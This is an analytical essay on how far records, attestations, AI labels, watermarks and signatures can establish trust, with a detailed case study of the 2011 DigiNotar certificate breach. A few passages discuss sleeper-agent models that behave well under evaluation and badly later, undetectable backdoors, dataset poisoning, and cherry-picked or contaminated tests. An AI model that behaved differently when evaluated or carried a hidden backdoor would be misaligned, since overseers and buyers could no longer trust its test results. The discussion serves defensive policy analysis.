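Good record-keeping can also make the evaluation look more reliable than it is. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar record for AI systems that assess grant applications. A checker can confirm that the approved model, scoring rules and prompt were in place, that nobody changed the output, and that the record is older than any dispute about it. All of this could be true of Fenwick's transcript even if Fenwick had cherry-picked it. If its model has a 20% chance of passing the test on any one run, the chance of at least one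 pass in ten independent runs is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Fenwick could prevent this suspicion by logging its test plan in advance and adding a numbered entry to the log at the start of every run. An evaluator would still need to know about any runs Fenwick made outside the logged system.

Fenwick might also have trained the model on the test questions. The data commitment helps a little, since Fenwick can prove that the questions are not on its list, but this check would miss reworded copies.

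Of the five entries, the hash of the served model is probably the closest to being checkable in practice. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, as a task that current methods can handle. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, because it would reveal tampering by an employee or intruder. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights. At the workshop, evidence about training was still a direction for future research.

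None of the entries would reveal a second model that Fenwick never declared.

### True records of dangerous models

Fenwick could make all five entries honestly and still release a dangerous model. Allen and colleagues argue that even knowing exactly what data a model was trained on isn't enough to predict how it will behave, because its behavior also depends on the training method and computing environment. They add that there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

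In May 2026, attackers compromised the automated build system of TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes. These were the first malicious packages on npm, a large software repository, with valid provenance statements in the SLSA format. The statements correctly named TanStack's code repository and build process. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the format, concluded that valid provenance had not protected users from the attack.

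AI models are harder to inspect than software packages, whose code an expert can read. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well during evaluation and badly later. A developer could log such a model's data, weights and test results truthfully, and a buyer who looked only for valid signatures would accept it.

Supporters can reply that records are meant to establish which model was tested and to limit the damage when someone finds a problem, not to replace safety tests. If researchers discover that a popular dataset contains poisoned documents, a company with good records can identify and withdraw every model it trained on that dataset, while a company without them would have to guess which models were affected. Allen and colleagues themselves accept that published hashes help users confirm they have an authentic,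 unmodified model.

This is a good argument for keeping records, but not for treating them as a seal of approval. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that transparency schemes can become a box-ticking exercise and give people false confidence. A buyer could easily take "verified" beside a model's name to mean "safe".

### Records that nobody acts on

Shen and colleagues doubt that even accurate disclosure will change much. American home buyers receive so many forms, about 50 for a federal home loan, that the warnings in them don't stop predatory lending. When the United States required food companies to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. AI developers could likewise list thousands of data sources and leave readers to find the important ones.

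Disclosure laws also often require the wrong information. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material, but an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book learns almost nothing from a "yes". Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer questions about individual works.

Attested records can do better on this point. The proofs that Meiklejohn and colleagues designed answer the author's question directly, apart from the problems of altered copies and false lists. Software can also check the records, so no employee has to study a form. A company can set its systems to reject any model whose hash doesn't match the evaluated model's, much as a browser rejects a bad certificate.

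Automatic refusal works only for questions that software can settle, such as whether two hashes match. People have to judge whether a dataset is fair or a test was demanding enough, so journalists, researchers and regulators will have to read those records and explain them to everyone else. If buyers reward something easy to count, such as the number of doctors who reviewed a medical chatbot's answers, developers will hire more doctors and may give each less time.

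### Small developers and powerful signers

A rule of refusing unsigned models would be hardest on people who share models for free. Signing takes almost no work, but somebody also has to keep the dataset lists, run the tests on suitable hardware and watch the log for forgeries. A large company has a security department to do this, but a student who adapts a public model over a weekend doesn't, and can't supply training records for the original model because someone else made it. Shen and colleagues caution against transparency laws that overburden small companies while larger ones carry on as before.

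Some of this burden is avoidable. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a sharing site could sign models automatically when people upload them, and that people who adapt a model could account only for what they added. For example, someone who uses a few hundred pictures to teach an image model a new visual style could commit to those pictures and leave the original model to its developer. Open developers also have an advantage, because anyone can download their weights, check the hash and repeat the safety tests without escrow.

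Limiting the power of signers is harder. Automatic signing would make the sharing site a gatekeeper. Sigstore relies on accounts with companies such as Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI. Protected hardware requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer. Any of these companies could shut out a developer by mistake, under government pressure or to hurt a rival. Having several competing signers would reduce this danger, but each additional signer would have keys that a thief could steal.

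The most practical compromise still relies on risk labels. It would require full records only from the developers of the most capable models, or for sensitive uses such as medicine, and allow hobbyists' models with a warning. Someone would have to decide which models are capable enough to need full records, and that decision is itself a risk label. A developer that wants to avoid the paperwork has an incentive to argue that its model falls just below the threshold.

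## What follows when a label is missing, removed or forged

A model without a risk label may be harmless, or its developer may have kept quiet about its dangers. Pictures and videos pose the same problem on a far larger scale. A video without an AI label may show a real event, it may come from an AI tool that adds no label, or someone may have removed the label.

A deceiver can get around a labelling scheme without forging anything, by presenting a fake with no label. Labels therefore protect viewers from deception only if nearly every fake carries one and the labels are very hard to remove. Marks on genuine items can help even if only one broadcaster uses them. If that broadcaster signs every video it publishes and tells its audience so, viewers have good reason to reject an unsigned video with its logo. Viewers do have to expect the signature, since otherwise they wouldn't notice when a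 deceiver leaves it off.

### Ten thousand videos

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 videos. Of these, 8,000 are real, 1,900 are harmless AI-generated videos such as cartoons and product demonstrations, and 100 are AI fakes meant to deceive. A viewer who picks a video at random has a 1% chance of getting one of the fakes.

Now suppose that 95% of the harmless AI videos carry a label, but only 10% of the deceptive ones do, because deceivers avoid labels or remove them. That leaves 8,000 real videos, 95 harmless AI videos and 90 deceptive ones without a label. The chance that an unlabelled video is deceptive is

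90 / (8,000 + 95 + 90) ≈ 1.1%

which is slightly worse than before anyone labelled anything. The labelled videos are actually safer, because only 10 of those 1,815 are deceptive, or about 0.6%.

Suppose instead that 60% of the real videos carry a signature of authenticity, perhaps from a news organisation, and that deceivers manage to get one for 1% of theirs. The chance that a signed video is deceptive is

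1 / (4,800 + 1) ≈ 0.02%

and for an unsigned one it is

99 / (3,200 + 1,900 + 99) ≈ 1.9%

An editor who needs flood footage for tonight's news would much prefer the signatures, because she can choose from 4,801 videos that are nearly fifty times less likely to be deceptive than a random one. Signatures help much less when someone has to judge a particular unsigned video, since 98% of unsigned videos aren't deceptive either. A website that rejected all unsigned videos would block 99 of the 100 deceptive ones, but also 3,200 real ones, including most of what bystanders film on old phones.

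Labels are better for judging whether AI made a video. AI made 20% of all the videos but 2.3% of the unlabelled ones, so the absence of a label is useful to a viewer who wants to know whether the beach in a hotel advert exists.

These results depend on the assumed rates, as the table shows.

| Share of videos that carry a mark | Chance that a marked video is deceptive | Chance that an unmarked video is deceptive |
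|---|---|---|
| AI labels on 95% of harmless and 10% of deceptive AI videos | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| AI labels on 95% of harmless and 50% of deceptive AI videos | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| AI labels on 95% of harmless and 99% of deceptive AI videos | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| Signatures on 60% of real and 1% of deceptive videos | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| Signatures on 5% of real and 1% of deceptive videos | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| Signatures on 60% of real and 30% of deceptive videos | 0.6% | 1.4% |

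If deceptive videos are labelled less often than average, an unlabelled video is more likely to be deceptive than a video picked at random from the whole collection. In the first row, 18% of all videos have a label but only 10% of deceptive ones do. An unlabelled video would be as trustworthy as a signed one in the fourth row only if more than 98% of the deceptive videos were labelled.

Signatures can work even when few real videos have them. If only 5% do, a signed video is still about four times safer than a random one, and unsigned videos are hardly any worse than before. But signatures lose most of their value if deceivers can get them easily, so the share of fakes that carry one matters most. The example also counts real videos with false captions as real, and neither scheme addresses them.

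The same arithmetic can be falsely reassuring when applied to whole AI models. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous and their developers declare 8 of them. An unlabelled model then has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% across all models. But the developers of the other two either missed the danger or hid it, and a regulator who inspects only declared models will never look at those two models. The low average is little reassurance if either one could help someone build a weapon.

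### Who discloses AI in political advertising

The 10% in the example is invented, but American election advertising gives some idea of what happens when advertisers would rather not disclose. Researchers at Wesleyan University found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI in the period up to 11 October 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI. Some only used AI in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, but another showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

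Political advertisers have a reason not to label fabricated videos, since labeling one means admitting to something that nearly all voters condemn. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, cites a survey in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

Omitting a disclaimer may be legal, since only 30 states require one in some form and there is no federal rule. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) connects the lack of disclosure to this patchwork of state laws. The 70% figure therefore measures what campaigns do under weak rules, and it might be much better under a uniform law with real penalties.

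On the other hand, the true rate of non-disclosure could easily be higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier release from the same research group, explains that the researchers followed news reports, watched for AI visuals and searched for adverts with an AI disclaimer. That last method can only find advertisers who disclosed, and a well-made AI video that no journalist noticed would probably be missing from the count. As of that September release, 69% of the adverts had no disclaimer and these accounted for 78% of the spending, so the average undisclosed advert had about 60% more money behind it than the average disclosed one.

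Enforcement has been slow even where a law exists. In July, Oregon's public broadcaster reported that state officials were investigating whether a candidate for Congress had broken a two-year-old law on disclosing AI in political adverts (OPB, 2026). He had posted the video adverts during the May primary, which he lost. Voters cast their ballots without a disclosure or a ruling.

### How well watermarks survive an attack

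Leaving out a visible disclaimer takes no skill, and removing a hidden watermark often takes only a little. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes specialised attacks that remove the watermark while keeping image quality high, though some cause slight blurring. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that attackers can erase or replace invisible image watermarks with few resources and no sophisticated methods.

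Better watermarks are harder to remove. *SERUM* (2026) presents a watermark for AI-made images and tests it against removal attacks that its detector had not seen in training. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked images by mistake, it recognised more than 99% of watermarked images after four of the attacks, and 91% and 88.5% after two more aggressive ones. After the most destructive attack it recognised 58%, much better than the best competing designs. Most of these figures come from 10,000 images each, but the 58% figure comes from 2,000.

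A determined deceiver will choose the most effective attack, so the 58% figure is more relevant to that case than the 99% figure. Some deceivers can also use a public detector to check which copies have lost their marks, which is one argument for restricting access to it.

A detector can also wrongly flag real videos. If it flagged 1% of the 8,000 real videos in the example, 80 would get an AI label, almost as many as there are deceptive videos. The website could reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a video, but it would then miss more of the AI videos whose marks an attack had weakened.

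### False marks

Removing a mark is only one way to mislead a checker. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced images whose signed C2PA record declared a human author, while a watermark in the same pixels identified them as AI-made. The record and the watermark each passed their own check. The two systems work independently, so software that reads only the signed record would present such an image as human work. Software that reads both could notice the contradiction, but someone would still have to decide which one to believe. This is a warning for positive attestation as well as for labels. (Forged camera signatures are a related danger.)

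A false mark can also discredit something genuine. If an attacker can put an AI watermark on a real photograph of police violence, the police can cite the watermark to dismiss the photograph. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that China's labelling rules penalise marking human-made content as AI-made, as well as removing labels. The photographer's best defence would be a signature made when the photograph was taken, so in this respect labels work better when honest people can also prove what they made.

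### Models without marks

A deceiver can avoid having to remove a watermark by using a model that doesn't add one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The text watermarks that Anthropic and Google use come from the software that chooses each word, not from the weights, so whoever runs that software can easily switch the watermark off without making the output worse. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights instead, but a user who has the weights may be able to weaken it by training them further.

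A regulator can fine the company that released the model, but can't recall the copies. Good watermarks on the big commercial services could therefore push deceivers towards open models without reducing deception much. This matters less if the open models make noticeably worse videos, but that disadvantage shrinks as they improve.

Positive attestation does not have this particular weakness. Downloading a video generator does not give anyone a broadcaster's private key.

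### How people read a missing label

Viewers don't know the rates in the example, so they have to guess what a missing label means. Psychologists first studied this with fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw a "disputed" tag on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 0.03. The headlines without a tag gained about 0.01, whether they were true or false, and this gain is the "implied truth effect". When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

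A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more obvious red stamp with the word "FALSE". Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps on three quarters of the false headlines, the figure was 16.1% for those with a stamp and 36.2% for those without. At these rates, the stamps reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if they reach about a third of them:

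6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) ≈ 32%

where 6.4 and 13.7 are the rise and fall in percentage points. The threshold may be lower on a real social network, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines, which made a missing stamp unusually reassuring.

Another group in this experiment also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps. This is encouraging for positive attestation because it suggests people can learn to be wary of unmarked items when they see marks on genuine ones. But participants received a clear explanation of the stamps, which few social networks will manage to provide.

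Pennycook and colleagues also show mathematically that a rational reader should trust a headline more when it has no warning, provided that fact-checkers warn only about headlines they believe to be false. AI labels, by contrast, describe how an item was made, not whether it is true. In the example with 10,000 videos, the chance that a video is AI-made falls from 20% to 2.3% when it has no label, but the chance that it is deceptive rises. A viewer can therefore take a missing label as evidence that a video isn't AI-made, but not as evidence that it isn't deceptive.

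Experiments with AI labels have given mixed results. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 people in Germany twelve posts in the style of Instagram and asked whether the events in them had really happened. Six of the images were AI-made, and two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. Labels reduced belief in an image by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057, about a fifth as much. The rise was statistically significant for genuine photographs, but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images. If that pattern is real, it supports labelling, because people should believe genuine photographs. The researchers warn that they had too few participants to be sure of it.

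*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two much larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true. By contrast, *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall change in how people saw unlabelled AI images, because two opposing effects cancelled out: labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic, but also made people more suspicious in general. The implied truth effect seems real but small for AI labels, and probably varies with how many labels people see and what they already think of AI.

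The most worrying result is that people who saw labels on AI images were worse at rejecting false claims beside human-made images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts that paired AI or human-made images with true or false claims. People who saw labels also doubted more of the true claims beside AI images. But when an AI image accompanied a false claim, people rejected the claim 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't.

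Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on this skill, where 0 means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41. One group relied on the labels even though some were on the wrong images. People took a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. A real photograph of a riot with the wrong city in the caption would have no label, so people would be more likely to believe the caption.

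People can also notice a label and still be persuaded by the content, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports for messages about public policy. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, a label made an article seem less accurate but did not raise general concern about misinformation. Labels that warn of harm may be better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation than labels that only mention AI, according to research summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026). But somebody has to judge what is harmful before adding such a warning, and an automatic mark can't make that judgement.

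Readers can miss positive marks too. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit and some of the AI images had a label. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made, and these people rated the news outlet lower. The labels did little to correct such mistakes. A photo credit is much weaker evidence than a cryptographic signature, but a reader who overlooks one could overlook the other. Signatures will probably help more when a browser or newsroom system checks them automatically than when readers have to look for them.

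### What imperfect labels can still do

Supporters of marking can concede most of these problems. Paquin (2025), who is enthusiastic about content credentials, compares them to clothing labels and accepts that people can remove, omit or fake them. He proposes using several layers of protection. In an interview with Cooper, the Adobe scientist John Collomosse describes combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Such backups help against accidental loss and careless deceivers, but not when a model adds none of the three.

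The stronger argument for labels is still that most AI output is honest. In the example, labels correctly identify 1,805 harmless AI videos, so viewers who care whether a video is AI-generated don't have to investigate. This information is useful even though the labels miss most of the deceptive videos, just as food labels are useful in supermarkets even though unlicensed street traders don't use them. But a website shouldn't present unlabelled videos as authentic.

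Labels can also make deception riskier. In the example, 5% of AI videos were deceptive before labelling, but 49% of those that remain unlabelled are. If a fact-checker can establish by other means that an unlabelled video is AI-made, that alone is a good reason to investigate its source. Fact-checkers do find such evidence. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe how those at the German news agency dpa exposed a fake picture of the boxer Mike Tyson, partly because his tattoos were wrong. Where disclosure is compulsory, a regulator could also punish the missing label without having to prove intent to deceive.

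How much this deters people depends on who they are. An extra hour of work and a slightly blurred picture may put off a bored teenager, but they're trivial to a campaign with an advertising budget of millions of dollars. *Unspectacular Feed* points out that the reliability of labels people apply themselves depends on social enforcement. A law like Oregon's will deter campaigns only if they expect officials to enforce it, preferably before the vote.

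Unlike labels, signatures can cast doubt on real content that lacks them. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* predicts that once people can prove that content is real, they will come to assume that anything unproven is AI-made. In the example, that assumption would be wrong for 3,200 real videos.

The two schemes work better together. If the website in the example used both, and no deceptive video carried both marks, 3,384 videos would have neither a label nor a signature, and 89 of these (2.6%) would be deceptive. That share is higher than under either scheme alone, and a fact-checker could examine a third as many videos and still see 89 of the 100 deceptive ones. A sensible default would then be to check an unmarked video more closely, especially before sharing it widely, without assuming it is genuine or fake.

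## How compromised certificate authorities went undetected

In the example with 10,000 videos, signatures were useful because deceivers could rarely get one. In July 2011 an intruder got at least 531 signed rogue certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that the major browsers trusted. Somebody then used one to impersonate Google and spy on internet users in Iran. DigiNotar had lost control of its signing machines, and afterwards it couldn't tell what they had signed. A laboratory, chip maker or auditor that signs claims about AI could end up in the same position.

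### Hundreds of authorities, each trusted for every site

Browsers come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept. In 2011 the list had about 600 entries, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any website. Even if a bank bought its certificate from a careful authority, browsers would still accept a certificate for the bank's address from the least careful authority on the list.

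Small risks add up across so many signers. Suppose each of the 600 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach that year would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The one-in-a-thousand example is invented, but two such breaches did happen in 2011, at DigiNotar and at Comodo, a much larger authority.

ENISA points out that this arrangement also gave websites little reason to pay for a careful authority, because doing so didn't protect them from the others. A politician or activist with a lot to lose couldn't switch to a stricter authority.

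Domain owners couldn't easily watch for fraud either. A website shows its certificate only to its visitors, so an attacker with a false certificate for Google shows it only to the victims. Google had no complete list of the certificates that any of the 600 authorities had signed in its name.

### What happened at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and the Dutch government's online services, including vehicle and property registration. On 30 August 2011 it hired the security company Fox-IT to investigate the breach. Fox-IT's chief executive reported first results within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a full account a year later.

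The intruder got in on 17 June through two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. From there the intruder reached the office network and, on 1 July, the part of the network that held the CA servers. After more than a week of failed attempts, the intruder produced 283 rogue certificates on 10 July. One covered every address ending in google.com, including Gmail.

DigiNotar had protected these servers well against physical break-ins. Staff needed a hand scan and a PIN code to enter the room, and two people had to approve each certificate. The private keys were in a separate security device that worked only after an employee activated them with a smartcard. However, all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password gave access to all of them, and Prins describes it as easy to crack. Many of the keys were also permanently active, because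 the servers used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. The intruder could therefore use the device to sign certificates without stealing a key.

DigiNotar had an automatic daily check that compared the certificates its servers issued with its administrative records. The check had stopped working, and it exposed the fraud as soon as staff repaired it on 19 July. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. It told neither the browser makers nor the public, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the problem. But those revocations covered only 332 of the 531 certificates, and the one for Google was still valid.

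The large-scale attack on Google's users began on 4 August. Besides a certificate, such an attack requires a way to divert the victims' traffic. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did this by feeding false answers to the servers that translate web addresses into numerical ones. When somebody tried to open Gmail, their browser connected to the attacker's machine, which presented DigiNotar's certificate. Most browsers accepted it. The attacker could then collect passwords and read stored email, or use the victim's mailbox to reset passwords on Facebook and Twitter.

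The fraud became public on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate that evening. (One line in the interim report dates this to 29 July, which must be a slip, since the same report gives the August date elsewhere.)

People often confuse the number of certificates in this case with the number of websites. Of the 531 rogue certificates, 344 carried a domain name, but only 46 of these names were different, because the intruder made many copies. For example, 26 were for google.com addresses in general and 25 were for the CIA's website. This confusion is probably why ENISA writes of false certificates for "hundreds of websites". The other 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", apparently to imitate other authorities, but none of those that Fox-IT recovered could be used to issue further certificates.

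The attack reached 298,140 internet addresses. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since an office can share one address and one person can use several. The interim report placed more than 99% of these addresses in Iran, and the final report corrected this to 95%. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled belonged to services that hide users' locations, so almost all the victims were in Iran.

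### The certificate that DigiNotar had no record of

When the Google certificate appeared on a public forum, Fox-IT looked for its serial number in the CA system's records and didn't find it. Investigators later recovered the number from a database file that somebody had deleted from the server.

The servers that issued the certificates also stored the logs, so an intruder with administrator rights could tamper with both. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore treat suspicious log entries as some evidence of what the intruder did, but don't treat their absence as evidence that nothing happened. They think the intruder may have copied the databases and logs, issued more certificates, and then restored the old copies, so the count of 531 rogue certificates is a minimum. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that they couldn't match to any known certificate. Some could have come from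 software errors, but users' browsers had sent queries about five of them, including the one for Google.

The CA software cryptographically signed blocks of log entries so that an administrator could detect changes. Prins noted in the interim report that the logs on the server for government certificates passed this check and showed no deletions. The final report found that somebody, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging on that server for eight hours on the night of 2 July. The log entries were all authentic, but nobody could say what the server had done during that time.

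Even good log entries were of limited use because they recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number DigiNotar needed to revoke it. Fox-IT had only a log entry for 198 of the rogue certificates.

### A revocation service that answered "good"

The web had a system for withdrawing bad certificates. When a browser received a certificate from a website, it could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to send the certificate's serial number to the authority that had issued it. The authority's server replied "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

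Under the standard of the time, a certificate authority's server normally returned "good" even for a serial number that the authority had no record of. DigiNotar's server gave that response 654,313 times for the false Google certificate before the company revoked it.

Certificates are positive attestations, but revocation works more like a negative label, since a certificate is accepted unless somebody has marked it as bad. The web therefore relied on negative labels to stop the certificates an intruder had obtained from DigiNotar, which couldn't revoke certificates it didn't know about.

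On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the default on 1 September, so that its server answered "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's administrative records. This invalidated unknown certificates without anyone having to find them. A June 2013 revision of the OCSP standard, with Santesson as first author, explicitly allowed this answer for certificates that an authority had never issued, but didn't require it.

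The new default could still miss some of the intruder's certificates, because a browser checks a certificate's status by sending its serial number rather than the whole certificate. Fox-IT couldn't rule out that the intruder had made certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. The server would have found those numbers in its records and returned the status "good".

A correct answer about a certificate's validity also has to reach the user. ENISA complained that browsers often skipped the check or gave no clear warning when it failed. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the check, and a browser that then accepts the certificate anyway is no safer than one that doesn't check at all. The agency wanted browsers to warn users whenever an authority didn't confirm that a certificate was valid. But users can dismiss warnings, as all but one of 300 did when a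 New Zealand bank accidentally let its certificate expire.

### Audits that missed the weaknesses

An independent auditor examined DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certificate authorities. Until shortly before ENISA wrote its analysis, DigiNotar's website displayed a statement that its "management system for issuance of certificates" complied with the standard.

Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had unpatched web servers, a weak administrator password and no secure central logging. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. The security company F-Secure found a page that Turkish hackers had left on DigiNotar's website in May 2009, which was still there when the scandal broke in 2011. F-Secure thought the earlier break-ins were probably unrelated to the 2011 one.

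The timing of the audits explains little of this. A yearly audit could easily have missed an intruder who was active for only about five weeks, but the old hackers' page had been online for more than two years. A more likely explanation is that the auditors concentrated on procedures. DigiNotar had impressive procedures, such as the hand scanner and the two-person approvals, but the intruder went around them.

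Technical testers did only somewhat better. The firm that regularly tested DigiNotar's defences investigated in July and reported that the intruder had taken over two of the CA servers, but Fox-IT later concluded that the intruder had taken over all eight. DigiNotar received the July report just before deciding that the danger had passed.

### How Chrome exposed the fraud

Google's Chrome browser detected a fraudulent certificate for Google sites that DigiNotar, its auditors and its revocation service had missed. From version 13, Chrome contained a short list of the public keys it would accept for most Google sites, a practice called key pinning. *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, lists the four authorities as Verisign, Google Internet Authority, Equifax and GeoTrust. If the certificate for one of these sites didn't lead back to one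 of those authorities, Chrome refused to connect.

DigiNotar wasn't on the list, so Chrome rejected its certificate for Google, and users couldn't click past the warning. On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted the warning on a Google support forum. Palmer (2011), who was working on a version of pinning for other websites, credited Chrome's pinning with uncovering the affair.

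Pinning worked without any information about the break-in because Chrome needed only a list of the certificate authorities Google used, and Google could supply that list with certainty.

This defence still protected only people who used Chrome to visit Google, not those who opened Gmail in another browser. The large-scale attack reached hundreds of thousands of addresses, yet more than three weeks passed between its start and the forum post. Chrome also made an exception for authorities that users had installed themselves, because many employers and antivirus programs inspect traffic that way. Anyone who could tamper with the victim's computer could exploit this exception.

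Pinning was also hard to extend to the rest of the web. Langley (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, called built-in pins "a crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Chrome updated so quickly. If Google changed its authority, a browser with the old list would lock its users out of Google. Evans (2013), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, proposed letting websites declare their own pins and described the built-in list as effective but impossible to scale.

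### Removing DigiNotar, keeping Comodo

Browser makers would normally have blocked only the bad certificates, but nobody had a full list of them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar entirely and told DigiNotar's customers to find another supplier (Mozilla, 2011). Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, the extent of the breach was still unknown, and attackers were using the certificates. The silence particularly annoyed Mozilla because some of the false certificates were for its own Firefox add-ons site.

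Mozilla couldn't block only certificates from after the break-in, because an issuer writes the date on its own certificates. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder could have produced backdated certificates that were indistinguishable in practice from genuine ones, so users could no longer rely even on certificates dated before June.

Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explains that even after DigiNotar was removed from its list of trusted authorities, Firefox might still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another authority had vouched for DigiNotar. Mozilla therefore had to keep DigiNotar's root certificate, the one at the top of its chain of signatures, in the browser and mark it as distrusted.

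The Dutch government at first asked for its certificates to be exempted because its computer emergency team believed that DigiNotar issued them separately and that the intruder hadn't reached them. Mozilla agreed to the exemption, but the government withdrew its assurance within days. On 3 September the state took operational control of DigiNotar and installed a director, and Google announced in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that Chrome would reject all of DigiNotar's certificate authorities. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

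Government services couldn't stop using DigiNotar's certificates immediately, so its government certificates stayed unrevoked until 28 September, 25 days after the state publicly withdrew its trust. The tax administration kept some of its certificates for longer, with extra security measures. Fox-IT couldn't examine two systems because the tax and customs service needed them running. DigiNotar's databases held about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones, so the 531 known rogue certificates made up less than half a percent of the total.

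Comodo fared much better after a similar attack in March 2011. It told the browser makers at once, and they blocked the individual certificates and kept Comodo on their lists. Fox-IT later found a script at DigiNotar containing a Persian phrase that had also turned up after the Comodo breach. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* adds that an anonymous hacker claimed responsibility for both attacks.

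Mozilla says it treated Comodo differently from DigiNotar because Comodo reported promptly and controlled the damage. That is a good reason, since signers who expect ruin after every honest report will stop reporting. But Comodo also had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA suggests that an authority of that size may be too large to fail. We can't tell from these two cases which reason mattered more, but they suggest that browser makers would have found it very hard to remove Comodo if it had behaved like DigiNotar.

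### If the signer vouches for AI

How much damage a thief can do with a signing key depends on whose key it is.

| Signer | What a thief could falsely certify | Whose claims become doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | That a doctored file is the laboratory's model | The laboratory's |
| Chip maker | That a machine is genuine and runs approved software | Those of every company that uses its chips |
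| Auditor | That a model passed a safety test | Those of every developer it audits |

A laboratory's key is the least dangerous of these, as long as customers check whose name is on the signature. Chip makers and auditors are more like certificate authorities, because they vouch for other companies. If a regulator accepted test reports from any of fifty auditors, a thief who wanted to forge a report about a particular model could steal the key of the auditor with the worst security.

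The regulator could use Chrome's solution and accept reports on each model only from one named auditor. Google wanted to catch false certificates for its own sites, but a dishonest AI developer might welcome a forged report that its model was safe, so the regulator should choose each auditor itself, or at least approve the choice.

DigiNotar's intruder didn't need to take a key out of its protective device to misuse it, and an intruder in a chip maker's signing system might not need to either. Fox-IT could clear only one of DigiNotar's authorities, used for card payments in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. AI signers could also keep their most important keys offline, though this would be easier for an auditor that signs a few reports a month than for a service that signs every answer a chatbot gives.

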